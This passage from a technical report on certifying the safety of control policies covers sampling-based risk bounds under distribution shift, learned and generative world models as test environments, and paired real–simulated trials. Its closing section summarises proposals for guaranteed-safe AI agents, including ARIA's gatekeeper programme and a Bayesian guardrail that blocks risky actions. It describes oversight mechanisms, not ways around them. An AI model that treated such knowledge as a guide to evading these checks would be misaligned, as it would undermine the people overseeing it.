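In the four-state chain from the section on exact verification, the policy fails when the gust probability w exceeds 0.282. Suppose w is below 0.18 on 99% of sampled days and above 0.282 on the other 1%, which are storms. With R = 0.1, the enlarged set starts at 0.182 and contains no additional days, so its probability is still 0.01. If μ = 0.001, the bound is 0.01 + 0.001/0.1 = 0.02. An average change of 0.001 can move 1% of the days by 0.1 each, which is almost enough to raise w from 0.18 to the failure threshold of 0.282 on those days.

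The bound is much worse if the policy comes close to failing on ordinary days. Suppose w is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.285, so the risk under P is again 1%. With R = 0.1, the enlarged set has probability 36% and the bound is 37%. The best choice, R = 0.017, gives 12.8%. The true worst case is 9.4%, reached by pushing the days nearest the threshold just over it. Two policies with the same certified risk can therefore differ greatly in how much change they tolerate.

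The engineers estimate P(V_R) by counting the sampled models that have a violating model within R and applying the binomial formula to that count. A single simulation of a sampled day is not enough to decide whether it counts. In the chain, they only have to check each day at w + R instead of w. In a larger model, they can give the verifier a small range around each sampled parameter value, as in parameter lifting, and count the model as a failure unless the policy is safe throughout the range.

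They can also try several values of R and keep the one that gives the lowest bound, if they divide β by the number of values tried.

### What more samples can buy

The next table continues the example with β = 10⁻⁶ for policies that pass on increasingly large samples. The Wasserstein column applies when no sampled day has a violating model within R = 0.1.

| Clean sampled days | ε | Total variation, ρ = 0.05 | Density ratio, L = 3 | Wasserstein, μ = 0.001 |
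|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,375 | 1% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 13,809 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 138,149 | 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.03% | 1.01% |

The sampled days all come from P and would look the same whether P′ was identical to P or at the edge of the ambiguity set, so sampling more of them can't reduce ρ or μ/R. If ρ = 0.05, no number of samples can bring the risk bound below 5%. Engineers can lower μ/R by choosing a larger R, but only until the enlarged set starts to include ordinary days.

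The density-ratio bound keeps shrinking with more clean days because the engineers have assumed that whatever is nearly impossible in the sampler is also nearly impossible in the valley. With L = 3, they need 4,138 clean days instead of 1,375 to bring the deployment risk down to 1%. The χ² bound also shrinks, but only in proportion to √ε when ε is small, so dividing it by ten takes about 100 times as many days.

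### From the Prokhorov metric to perturbed samples

Erdoğan and Iyengar introduced ambiguity sets to the scenario approach in 2006, using the Prokhorov metric. Two distributions P and P′ are within r of each other in this metric if every event E satisfies P′(E) ≤ P(E_r) + r, where E_r contains everything within r of E. If V is the set of environment models on which the policy is unsafe, the risk under P′ is therefore at most P(V_r) + r. According to the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), Erdoğan and Iyengar worked out how many samples are enough for the sampled problem to be a good approximation to the original with high probability.

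Two obstacles limited the use of this result. First, the design has to satisfy the requirement everywhere in a small region around each sample. This creates infinitely many constraints per sample, and *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) describes the sampled problem as intractable for that reason. Second, according to Heinlein and colleagues, the metric is hard to evaluate even for common distributions.

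The Prokhorov radius also uses one number for two purposes: the distance that most days may move and the share of days that may move further. By the Markov argument, a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 guarantees only that the Prokhorov distance is at most √0.001, or about 0.032. In the example with the gap, this gives a bound of 0.042 instead of 0.02.

The Lévy–Prokhorov version separates the two numbers. Engineers assume that each day moves by at most r, except for a share ρ of days that may change in any way, and the bound becomes P(V_r) + ρ. Setting r = 0 gives the total variation bound. With r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the example again gives 0.02, but the assumption is easier to explain to an operator and allows ice on 1% of days. The same assumption also works with conformal prediction. If a new error exceeds some margin with probability at most ε, and errors grow by at most r on all but a share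 ρ of days, then adding r to the margin guarantees that the risk of exceeding it is at most ε + ρ.

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for infinitely many constraints and extends the Wasserstein bound to designs chosen on the same sample. The designer adds a finite number of perturbed copies of each sample to the problem, or none, and solves it as usual. To certify the design, the designer then counts the samples that either have a violation within R or touch the limits of the design. The designer puts this count, called the adversarial complexity, into a formula much like the wait-and-judge bound and adds μ/R to the result. The copies improve the design, but the certificate is valid however crudely the designer chose them. It holds even if an adversary picks the deployment distribution after seeing the finished design,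 as long as that distribution is within μ of P.

Campi and colleagues tested the bound on a simple geometric problem with 500 random points from a disk of radius 1. The design was the smallest convex shape containing all the points, and a new point outside it counted as a violation. With a Wasserstein distance of μ = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, the best of 30 values of R was 0.023, which gave a bound of 20.9%. About 4.3 percentage points of this came from μ/R and the rest from the count. When they moved probability from just inside the shape to just outside it, the actual risk was 11.8%. The bound was less than twice the risk in this plausible bad case, which is good for a method that assumes nothing about P. With 2,000 points, a tenth of the Wasserstein distance and 99.99% confidence, the bound was 6.6%, and the same shift in probability gave a risk of 3.7%.

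Fitting to perturbed copies of the data can greatly lower the bound on risk. On flight data, Campi and colleagues fitted one prediction band to the recorded points alone and another to 15 perturbed versions of each point. The second band was 18% wider, but the upper bound on the probability that some allowed perturbation would fall outside it was 2.9%, compared with 12% for the first band.

Two later studies apply this theorem to engineering problems. In *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach*, the manager of a car park uses the batteries of parked electric cars to store energy for nearby households. The manager must schedule the batteries so that the promised storage stays available, without knowing when the cars will leave. The designers perturbed each simulated training sample six times, set μ to 0.001, and tried 30 values of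 R with an overall β of 10⁻⁵. They tested the schedules on 40 shifted distributions inside the ambiguity set, with 10,000 draws from each.

With 500, 1,000 and 2,000 training samples, the robust schedule's average violation rate stayed below its certified bound. A schedule designed without perturbed copies had a considerably higher rate, which exceeded the level certified for the robust schedule with 2,000 samples. The comparison supports training on perturbed samples, but it is a weak test of the bound, because the bound has to hold for the worst distribution in the set and the reported rates are averages over 40 of them.

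In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) estimated where a system with unknown dynamics can go. From 1,000 simulated trajectories, they learned a region for each time step that should contain the system's state. A new trajectory counts as a violation if it falls outside the region at any time step. They then tested the regions on 3,000 trajectories whose starting positions and disturbances were slightly shifted and about 5% more variable. The violation rate stayed below the bound for all three region shapes they tried.

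The Wasserstein radius for this mild shift was 0.0243. In their experiment on perturbations alone, Pantazis and Chong had allowed each coordinate to move by up to 0.03. If R were also 0.03, the term μ/R would be 0.81, so a useful bound needs a much larger R and regions with extra margin. They acknowledge that μ/R can grow a lot for very different distributions unless the designer adjusts R, and they propose building the ambiguity set into the training.

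### When the distribution drifts

The weather may also change while the engineers collect their sample. In *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment*, Shukla, Zhang and Xie (2024) let each sample come from a different distribution, with limits on the Wasserstein distances between the distributions. They aim to bound the risk under the distribution of the next draw. Their design has to meet the requirement throughout a region around each sample, and the regions can differ in size. When the distribution stays the same, their guarantees reduce to the classical ones.

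For a policy fixed in advance, a simple version follows from the results above. Suppose the distribution on day i is within μᵢ of tomorrow's. Then tomorrow's risk is at most the probability of V_R on day i plus μᵢ/R. This bound holds for every recorded day, so it also holds on average. As in the earlier example of a windier valley, a clean sample bounds the average probability of V_R over the recording period by ε, so tomorrow's risk is at most ε plus the average of the μᵢ divided by R.

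When the distribution of w drifts, including older days can loosen the bound more than the larger sample tightens it. Suppose the drift is at most 0.00001 a day, with R = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶. With 1,375 clean days, ε is 1%, but the drift adds 6.9 percentage points, for a total of 7.9%. Using only the most recent 520 days would reduce the total to 5.2%, and using 5,000 days would increase it to 25%. The engineers should choose the length of the record before they look at the results, as with any other sample size.

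### Where the radius comes from

All these bounds require someone to supply a radius. Campi and colleagues assume that the user knows μ. In the car park study, μ is a design parameter that the manager would calibrate from past variation. Pantazis and Chong could calculate a suitable radius because they had created the shifted distribution. Heinlein and colleagues say the radius is difficult to estimate and suggest bootstrapping, or resampling the data to see how much the fitted distribution varies. Bootstrapping measures the uncertainty in the distribution that the engineers fit to their weather records, but it doesn't show how next year's weather will differ from those records.

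Records from the deployment valley would help, but the number of days of records needed to estimate a Wasserstein distance grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For example, suppose each parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, all values are equally likely, and the distance between two models is their largest difference in any parameter. The models within 0.1 of a sampled one then form a cube with sides of at most 0.2, which covers at most 0.2ᵈ of the space when there are d parameters. Covering half the space therefore takes at least 0.5 × 5ᵈ samples, which is three for one parameter, 4.9 million for ten, and a number with 629 digits for the drone's 900.

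With fewer samples than this, most new models are more than 0.1 from every sampled one. Two samples from the same distribution then appear more than 0.05 apart on average, 50 times the μ in the example. Better estimators can't avoid the exponential growth without assumptions about the structure of the distributions.

The other distances are no easier to estimate. Two samples from the same continuous distribution have no values in common, so the total variation distance computed directly from them is 1. A finite record can't give an upper limit on L, because it can't rule out a rare kind of weather that is far more common in the valley than in the sampler.

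The engineers usually have to choose the radius by judgement, and the certificate has a confidence of 99.9999% only if that judgement is right. If there is a 10% chance that μ is really 0.01 instead of 0.001, there is a 10% chance that the bound should have been 0.11 instead of 0.02. With the Wasserstein distance, the engineers also have to judge how large a change in temperature counts as much as a given change in wind, and a poor choice can make dangerous changes look small.

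### Smaller sets and honest radii

One way to avoid working in 900 dimensions is to compare distributions of safety scores instead of distributions of weather. For the drone, the score is the policy's crash probability on a given day, and the risk depends only on the distribution of that one number. In one dimension, the error in an estimated distribution shrinks as 1/√n, however many parameters determine the score.

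But engineers who can compute the score on real days can also apply the binomial bound to those days directly. With 100 clean days from the valley and β = 10⁻³, this bounds the risk at 6.7%, whereas using the estimated distribution of scores would leave an error of up to 19 percentage points. The score is more useful for applying data from some places to a new one. If the drone has already flown in five valleys, the engineers can measure how far the scores shifted from the generator to reality in each, and use the largest shift as the radius for the sixth. If the six valleys are interchangeable, the sixth has a larger shift than all the others with probability at most 1/6. This guarantee is far weaker than the usual confidence levels, but the radius is based on measured shifts.

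A bound can also allow only the changes that the engineers expect. Suppose storms make up 1% of the sampled days, and the policy's risk is at most 10% on storm days and 0.5% on calm days, or about 0.6% overall. In deployment, storms may occur on up to 5% of days, but the distribution of conditions within each kind of day stays the same. A general density-ratio bound with L = 5 gives about 3%. Recalculating the average with the new storm frequency gives 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 1%.

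If nobody can bound how often storms occur, the engineers can use a credal set, which is a set of distributions, usually convex, that represents incomplete knowledge. Here it contains every mixture of storms and calm days. The risk under a mixture is an average of the risks under its components, so it can't exceed the larger of them. If the policy passes on 1,375 storms and 1,375 calm days, its risk is at most 1% for every possible storm frequency, with β = 10⁻⁶. The engineers don't have to divide β between the two tests, because they certify the policy only if it passes both, and a policy whose risk exceeds 1% in either kind of weather has less than a 10⁻⁶ chance of passing that test. They don't have to specify a radius, but they must list every kind of weather.

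The engineers can also leave the radius open and report the largest shift for which the certificate still holds. If the operator can accept a risk of 5%, the example with ε = 0.01 allows a total variation distance of 0.04, a density ratio of 5, or a Wasserstein distance of 0.004 with R = 0.1. The engineers can calculate these figures from the sample and the verifier's results, without guessing how much the weather will change. The operator still has to judge whether the real shift is smaller, but may be better placed to do so. A total variation distance of 0.04 corresponds to about 15 days a year of weather unlike anything in the sampler. An operator who knows that ice forms on the rotors on 30 days a year can tell that the certificate doesn't cover this valley.

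## Drawing models from learned and generative world models

Many machines work in environments for which nobody has written a simulator, so developers increasingly train a neural network on recordings to predict what would happen next. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines such a world model as a distribution over future states, given the history and the actions the agent might take. Engineers can sample from it as often as they like, and the binomial bound applies to the results unchanged. The meaning of ε depends on what varies between draws.

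| What the engineers draw | What differs between draws | What ε bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from a posterior distribution | The engineers' beliefs about one real environment | The probability they should give to the policy being unsafe there |
| A separately trained network | The random choices made in training | The share of training runs that would produce a model in which the policy is unsafe |
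| A latent code | The scene | The share of generated scenes in which the policy is unsafe |
| A random seed | A single rollout | The probability that a generated rollout fails |

None of these is the share of real environments in which the policy is unsafe.

### Weights from a posterior

Suppose the engineers know the form of the equations but not the parameters. Bayes' rule combines a prior with recorded data to give a posterior distribution, and each draw from the posterior is a complete environment model. In the four-state chain, the only parameter is the gust probability w, and the policy fails when w exceeds 0.282. Before any data, two priors meant to express ignorance gave risks of 72% and 92%. If the engineers then record 20 gusts in 100 steps, the risks fall to about 4% and 5%.

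Given the data, the two priors lead to nearly the same conclusions about w, but both assume that w is the same in every cell. If gusts are more common beside the obstacle, no single value of w describes the valley, and more data only make the engineers more confident in a wrong model.

*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) deals with systems whose state the sensors don't measure directly. No formula gives the posterior in general, so the method samples it with a random walk over parameter values. At each step, the program proposes new parameters and runs a particle filter, which simulates many possible histories of the hidden state and estimates how well the parameters explain the measurements. The program then accepts or rejects the proposal by comparing its fit and prior probability with those of the current parameters.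 In the long run, the walk visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability.

The early steps depend on where the walk started, so the engineers discard them, but no theorem gives the number to discard. Successive steps are also correlated, but the bound needs independent draws. The engineers can keep only every tenth or hundredth step, or they can run a separate walk for each draw. Separate walks take longer but make the draws independent by construction. Lefringhausen and colleagues assume that one of these remedies has worked.

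For each draw they sample the future disturbances and count the draws in which a fixed control law violates a constraint. As with one simulated flight per day, this count bounds the average probability of failure, not the risk. In an earlier version, *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States* (2023), the team designed and certified the controller on the same draws, using non-convex scenario theory. They switched to separate validation draws because the old method was conservative and required too much computation.

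*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) derives a guarantee about the real system rather than about a share of models. Its method draws whole functions from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, and calculates how many draws it takes so that, with high probability, at least one is close to the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe in every drawn function, with a margin for the remaining error, is then safe in the real system. The guarantee requires bounded disturbances and dynamics that don't change too abruptly.

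### Ensembles share their mistakes

Posterior sampling is rarely practical for a network with millions of weights, so developers usually train several networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Such an ensemble is a very small sample. If a policy is safe in all members of a five-network ensemble, the zero-failure bound at β = 10⁻³ is 75%. Lowering the bound to 5% requires 135 networks, all with no failures.

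Training 135 models is feasible if they are small. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained each network for a simulated four-legged robot in under an hour on a 2017 laptop, so 135 would take about five days. But if the policy were safe in all of them, that would show only that retraining on the same recordings rarely produces a model in which it is unsafe. None of the models would capture anything missing from the recordings.

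Singh also measured how far disagreement understates the error. The simulator's uncertainty estimate is the spread between five output heads that share one trunk. Over rollouts of 100 steps, the spread correlated strongly with the error (rank correlation 0.90). But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated estimate. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 17 times the predicted one.

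An ensemble of separately trained networks can have the same problem. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that members that converge to similar solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. Suppose each of M members has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance between members is (1 − ρ)σ², but the error of their average has variance [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]σ². With ρ = 0.9 and five members, the typical error of the average is about three times the standard deviation between members. Training 100 members instead of five reduces that error by only 1%.

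### Scenes and seeds

Some generators turn a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a scene. If the engineers keep the code fixed, they can run the policy in the same scene many times and estimate its failure probability there, as they would for a sampled day.

Video world models often don't allow this. They start from random noise and refine it into a video that fits a first image and the robot's actions. Two rollouts from the same image can differ in anything the image doesn't show, such as the weight of a cup. Suppose one real cup in ten is so heavy that the robot always drops it, and the robot never drops the others. In the world model, every cup might instead be heavy in one rollout in ten. The average failure rate is 10% in both. But if the specification allows a failure probability of up to 20% per cup, the risk is 10% in reality and zero in the world model.

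### A hazard the generator never produces

A learned generator can leave out a hazard, as the earlier weather generator left out ice. Suppose ice forms on the drone's rotors on 2% of real days and the policy violates the specification whenever it does. The engineers draw a million generated days and find violations on 800 of them. With β = 10⁻⁶, the binomial bound is just under 0.1%, or about one day with a violation every three years. The true risk is at least 2%, or about seven such days a year.

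The million draws are independent given the generator, as the theorem requires, but they share all its errors. The generator could have learned about ice only from the real days in its training data. A record of 100 days has a 13% chance of containing no icy days. A 99.9% chance of at least one icy day requires 342 days, and a network may well fail to learn something that appears only once in its training data.

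The policy may also be weak in the same conditions that the generator fails to cover. A policy trained on the same recordings as the generator has never encountered ice either, so it is especially likely to fail there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that evidence from a world model depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the relevant conditions.

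The engineers can use new real days to bound the gap. They first fix a rule for deciding whether a real day resembles something the generator produces. If all of 342 new days meet the rule, then with 99.9% confidence (β = 10⁻³), at most 2% of real days fall outside the generator's range. The engineers have to add this 2% to the generator's bound, plus a distance-based allowance if the generator gets the frequencies of the remaining days wrong.

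### Barrier certificates in a latent space

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use a generative model to find situations where a policy's safety is uncertain, and then train on them.

They first train a policy on simulator images with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. At the same time, they train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a latent code and reconstructs the image from it. They then record 1,000 trajectories of the trained policy and label each as safe or unsafe. From these they fit two barrier certificates, which are linear functions of the latent code. One gives a cautious estimate of the safe region and the other a generous one.

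States between the two boundaries are "tentatively unsafe". The program picks latent codes close to these states, decodes them, and finds the starting states whose trajectories led there. It continues training from those starting states, and the team then recomputes the bounds.

They tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The table shows their lower and upper bounds on the probability of violating the safety constraint, at a stated confidence of 99.9%. The last column gives the result of the same amount of extra training with ordinary PPO.

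| Environment | Before the second phase | After the second phase | Ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.62 to 0.94 on Ant and from 0.80 to 0.96 on CartPole. The closest competitor, an adversarial training method, reached 9% to 24% and 10% to 19%. Choosing the training situations this way seems to help, though with an upper bound of 18%, nearly one run in five could still be unsafe.

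"Probably approximately safe" refers to new trajectories in the same simulator, and Prashant and Easwaran assume that the trajectories they sample represent those in deployment. The autoencoder only helps choose where to train, and the simulator produces every trajectory. Unrealistic latent codes would therefore waste training time but wouldn't invalidate the count of unsafe runs. The certificate covers the policy in only one environment.

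Prashant and Easwaran's bounds are too optimistic because they use a simplified formula for discarded constraints, which omits the factor for choosing which ones to discard. With one adjustable variable and no violations, this formula gives a bound of zero for any sample size. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, three variables, 21 discarded models and β = 10⁻⁶, it gives 4.8%, while the original theorem gives 6.2%. Measuring the final policy's failure rate with a held-out test avoids this problem.

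### Correct rankings and wrong failure rates

World models are much less reliable for estimating a policy's failure rate than for comparing policies. A comparison is enough for a developer choosing between policies, but a safety certificate requires the failure rate.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the video generator Veo 2 to predict what the four cameras of a two-armed robot would show. The policy receives the predicted images and chooses its next movements, Veo predicts the result, and this repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot completed the task. The team compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in Veo and on real robots. Success rates in Veo were lower than the real ones, but they correlated strongly with them and ranked the policies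 accurately.

The team also edited the first image to add objects or change the background, and built real copies of the edited scenes. Veo correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would harm the strongest policy most and extra toys on the table least. Editing lets engineers test hazards that the generator doesn't produce by itself, but someone has to think of them first. In one edited scene, a robot told to grab a block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The real robot did the same unsafe things when the team recreated both scenes with props. As with any falsification, these tests don't show how common the failures are.

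Some newer world models estimate success rates more accurately. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes one that ranked eight policies perfectly, with success rates off by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7 at most. A comparison model underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Both models were checked against a conventional simulator. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with results from real robots for six policies, each evaluated on the same 90 sessions. That test was easier in one respect, because the world model received each policy's sequence of actions and the policies didn't have to react to generated images.

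The errors can also make policies look better than they are. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made the tasks easier than they were on the real robot, although the comparison is rough because it used only five real runs per policy and task. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877 with real success rates and attributes large errors in competing models to hallucinated successes. It used 20 real runs per policy, so the measured real success rate was uncertain by about 11 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time.

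Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, use the term "outcome preservation" for whether a generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real one would have. Suppose a world model shows a failure in a share a of the cases where the robot would really fail, and in a share b of those where it would succeed. If the real failure rate is r, the simulated rate is

ar + b(1 − r)

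This rises with r whenever a is larger than b, so the ranking can be perfect while the rates are badly wrong.

*ProWorld* (2026) gives a real example. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, and the best-fitting line was predicted = 0.82 × real + 10.53, with both rates in percent. This corresponds to *a* ≈ 89.5% and *b* ≈ 7.5%. The table extends the line to safer policies and compares it with a hypothetical world model that shows only one in five real failures and no false ones.

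| Real failure rate | Simulated rate on the *ProWorld* line | Simulated rate if four in five failures are missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 15.7% | 2% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.02% |

Both columns rank the policies correctly. In the first, nearly all of a safe policy's simulated failures are false alarms, so its estimated failure rate is many times too high. In the second, every policy's estimated failure rate is a fifth of the true rate.

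A world model can plausibly miss four failures in five. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations and ran them in a simulator to see which failed. A world model fine-tuned on the standard data assigned values indicating success to 80% of 484 failing action sequences. It was also no better than chance at telling failing sequences from successful ones. The researchers suggest that training on only one action in each situation does not require a model to learn what a different action would do.

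Training on the altered demonstrations, including those that still succeeded, cut the 80% to between 30% and 43%. In the most closely examined model, the share of successes mistaken for failures rose from 31% to 38%, so part of the improvement came from predicting failure more often overall. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar repair that reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, mainly by making the model less likely to show failed grasps as successes.

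A world model can predict a policy's overall success rate correctly and still be wrong about when the policy fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, looked for small changes in a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success in a conventional simulator. They tested seven world models on 60 such pairs of scenes, and 95% of the predicted changes in success were too small. In one case, rotating a bottle by 20 degrees reduced success from 100% to zero. Two models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement.

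A world model that smooths out the differences between scenes can get the average failure rate right and still put most of the dangerous scenes below the specification's threshold, which makes the risk look lower than it is.

Realistic images don't guarantee correct outcomes. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models with higher scores for steady backgrounds tended to be worse evaluators, since a frozen video has a perfectly steady background. Models that produced convincing short clips could also drift badly over 40 seconds. Accurate short-term predictions aren't enough either. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released robot simulator on data from the physics model used for testing. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained inside 13 of them failed to walk.

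### Correcting the rate with paired trials

Engineers can correct a biased failure rate if they run some trials both in reality and in the world model. They draw a large number of real scenes, simulate the policy in all of them, and pick a few at random for real trials. The estimate is

simulated failure rate + average of (real outcome − simulated outcome) over the pairs

where an outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The second term estimates the world model's bias, so the sum is right on average however biased the world model is. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

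Suppose the policy fails in 4% of 100,000 simulated scenes. In 100 paired trials, it fails twice in both reality and simulation, four times only in reality, and once only in simulation. The real failure rate in these trials is (4 − 1)/100 = 3 percentage points higher than the simulated rate, so the corrected failure rate is 4% + 3% = 7%. The real trials alone give 6%. The corrected rate is higher because the simulated failure rate was only 3% in the paired scenes, which suggests that they were slightly easier than average.

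The differences have a standard deviation of 0.22, so their average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The error in the simulated rate is only 0.06 points. The table shows how the total depends on the two sample sizes.

| Paired real trials | Simulated scenes | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 2.2 |
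| 100 | 10 million | 2.2 |
| 400 | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 |

Ten million simulations improve on the 100 real trials by less than a tenth. Quadrupling the real trials halves the error.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured the benefit of adding physics simulations to real trials of a robot arm. They used 60 paired trials and confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Across the two policies they tested, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. When they reused simulated objects to reach 50,000 simulations, the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000. In a set of conditions where the correlation was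 close to zero, the simulations didn't help.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to delicate manipulation tasks. It assigns about 90% of the permitted error probability to the paired differences and the rest to the simulations, because pairs are much scarcer.

The correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose a policy really fails 1% of the time and the world model has the error rates of the ProWorld line. False alarms then occur in about 7.4% of the pairs, and the differences have seven times the variance of the real outcomes. The engineers would need seven times as many real trials to match the precision of an estimate made without the world model.

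For rare failures the limit is stricter. The world model either reproduces a real failure or misses it, so the real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of missed failures. Only real trials can reveal missed failures. If 100 pairs contain none, the binomial bound on their rate is 6.7% with β = 10⁻³, the same bound that 100 failure-free real trials would give without a world model. Unless the engineers assume something about the world model's accuracy, certifying a failure rate of 0.1% takes at least 6,905 real trials, however many simulations they add. The usual standard-error formula does not show this limit, because it gives an error of zero for the correction when all the pairs agree.

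The simulated scenes also have to come from the same distribution as the paired ones. Badithela and colleagues could meet this condition only approximately, since they paired 120 real objects and took the additional simulated ones from a library of 3D models. A generator that invents the scenes can violate it completely. Suppose the world model simulates ice correctly when it starts from a photograph of an icy rotor, but the scene generator never produces an icy rotor. If the paired trials cover 1,000 real days, about 20 of them icy, and the drone crashes on the icy days both in reality and in simulation, the average difference between the two is zero. If the drone never crashes in the generated scenes, the corrected failure rate is also zero, even though the paired trials contain about 20 real crashes. Engineers can avoid this by starting every simulation from a photograph taken on a randomly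 chosen real day, which costs far less than a real flight.

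## Whether the guarantee carries over to general-purpose AI agents

The drones and robots discussed so far each do one job in surroundings that engineers can at least partly describe. A general-purpose AI agent, such as a language model that browses the web, runs code and sends messages, has no fixed job or surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that even such agents should come with a numerical safety guarantee, and describes what would be needed to produce it.

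### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Their design has three parts besides the agent. The world model describes how the agent's outputs affect the world, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a quantified guarantee that the agent meets the specification in the world model. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number falls within a permitted range. For the drone, the number could be the crash probability and the range 0 to 0.1.

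The definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them. If there is a distribution, engineers could sample world models from it and apply the scenario approach.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't propose this calculation, although one of them, Alessandro Abate, also worked on the sampled-MDP methods of Rickard and Schnitzer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. Tests that fill in a template at random reach only level 3. A level 8 verifier has a formula for how much it has not covered after a finite time, and a level 9 verifier gives a bound on the failure probability that is never too low. A scenario bound can be too low with probability β, so it belongs near level 8, provided the engineers sample from the right distribution.

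They do make one simple sampling argument, concluding that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. By the zero-failure formula, the confidence in that conclusion is 63%. Reaching 95% would take three million such miles.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this idea since 2024. The original plan, set out in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an agent act only within limits the gatekeeper could prove safe. Dalrymple wanted the probability of an unsafe outcome to be at most p for every starting condition in an infinite family. For the drone, the policy would have to meet its specification every day, which is a stricter requirement than a scenario bound.

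In case proofs turned out to be infeasible, the programme also planned to explore certificates that record a run of a randomised algorithm, including algorithms with PAC guarantees. A checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a verifiable public source, so that developers could not pick a lucky sample. Engineers could record a scenario test in the same way.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped the selection of a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Nora Ammann then succeeded him as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she moves the £18 million meant for machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers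 has become less likely.

ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. The programme ends in late 2027.

A proof that a program never reveals a password can cover every possible input, so it doesn't need a distribution of worlds. ARIA has therefore prioritized applications where sampling hardly matters. Some work on uncertain environments was already under way. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a project in which Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, another of Schnitzer's co-authors, would use probabilistic models and the PRISM model checker to evaluate AI systems that manage business processes. Ammann's plan also calls for a modelling language that can express both probabilities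 and sets of possibilities with no probabilities assigned, but it doesn't propose bounding risk by sampling world models.

### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same three parts but checks each action just before the agent takes it. The system keeps a list of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to every possible observation, and updates the theories' posterior probabilities as data arrive. A guardrail blocks an action if any still-plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

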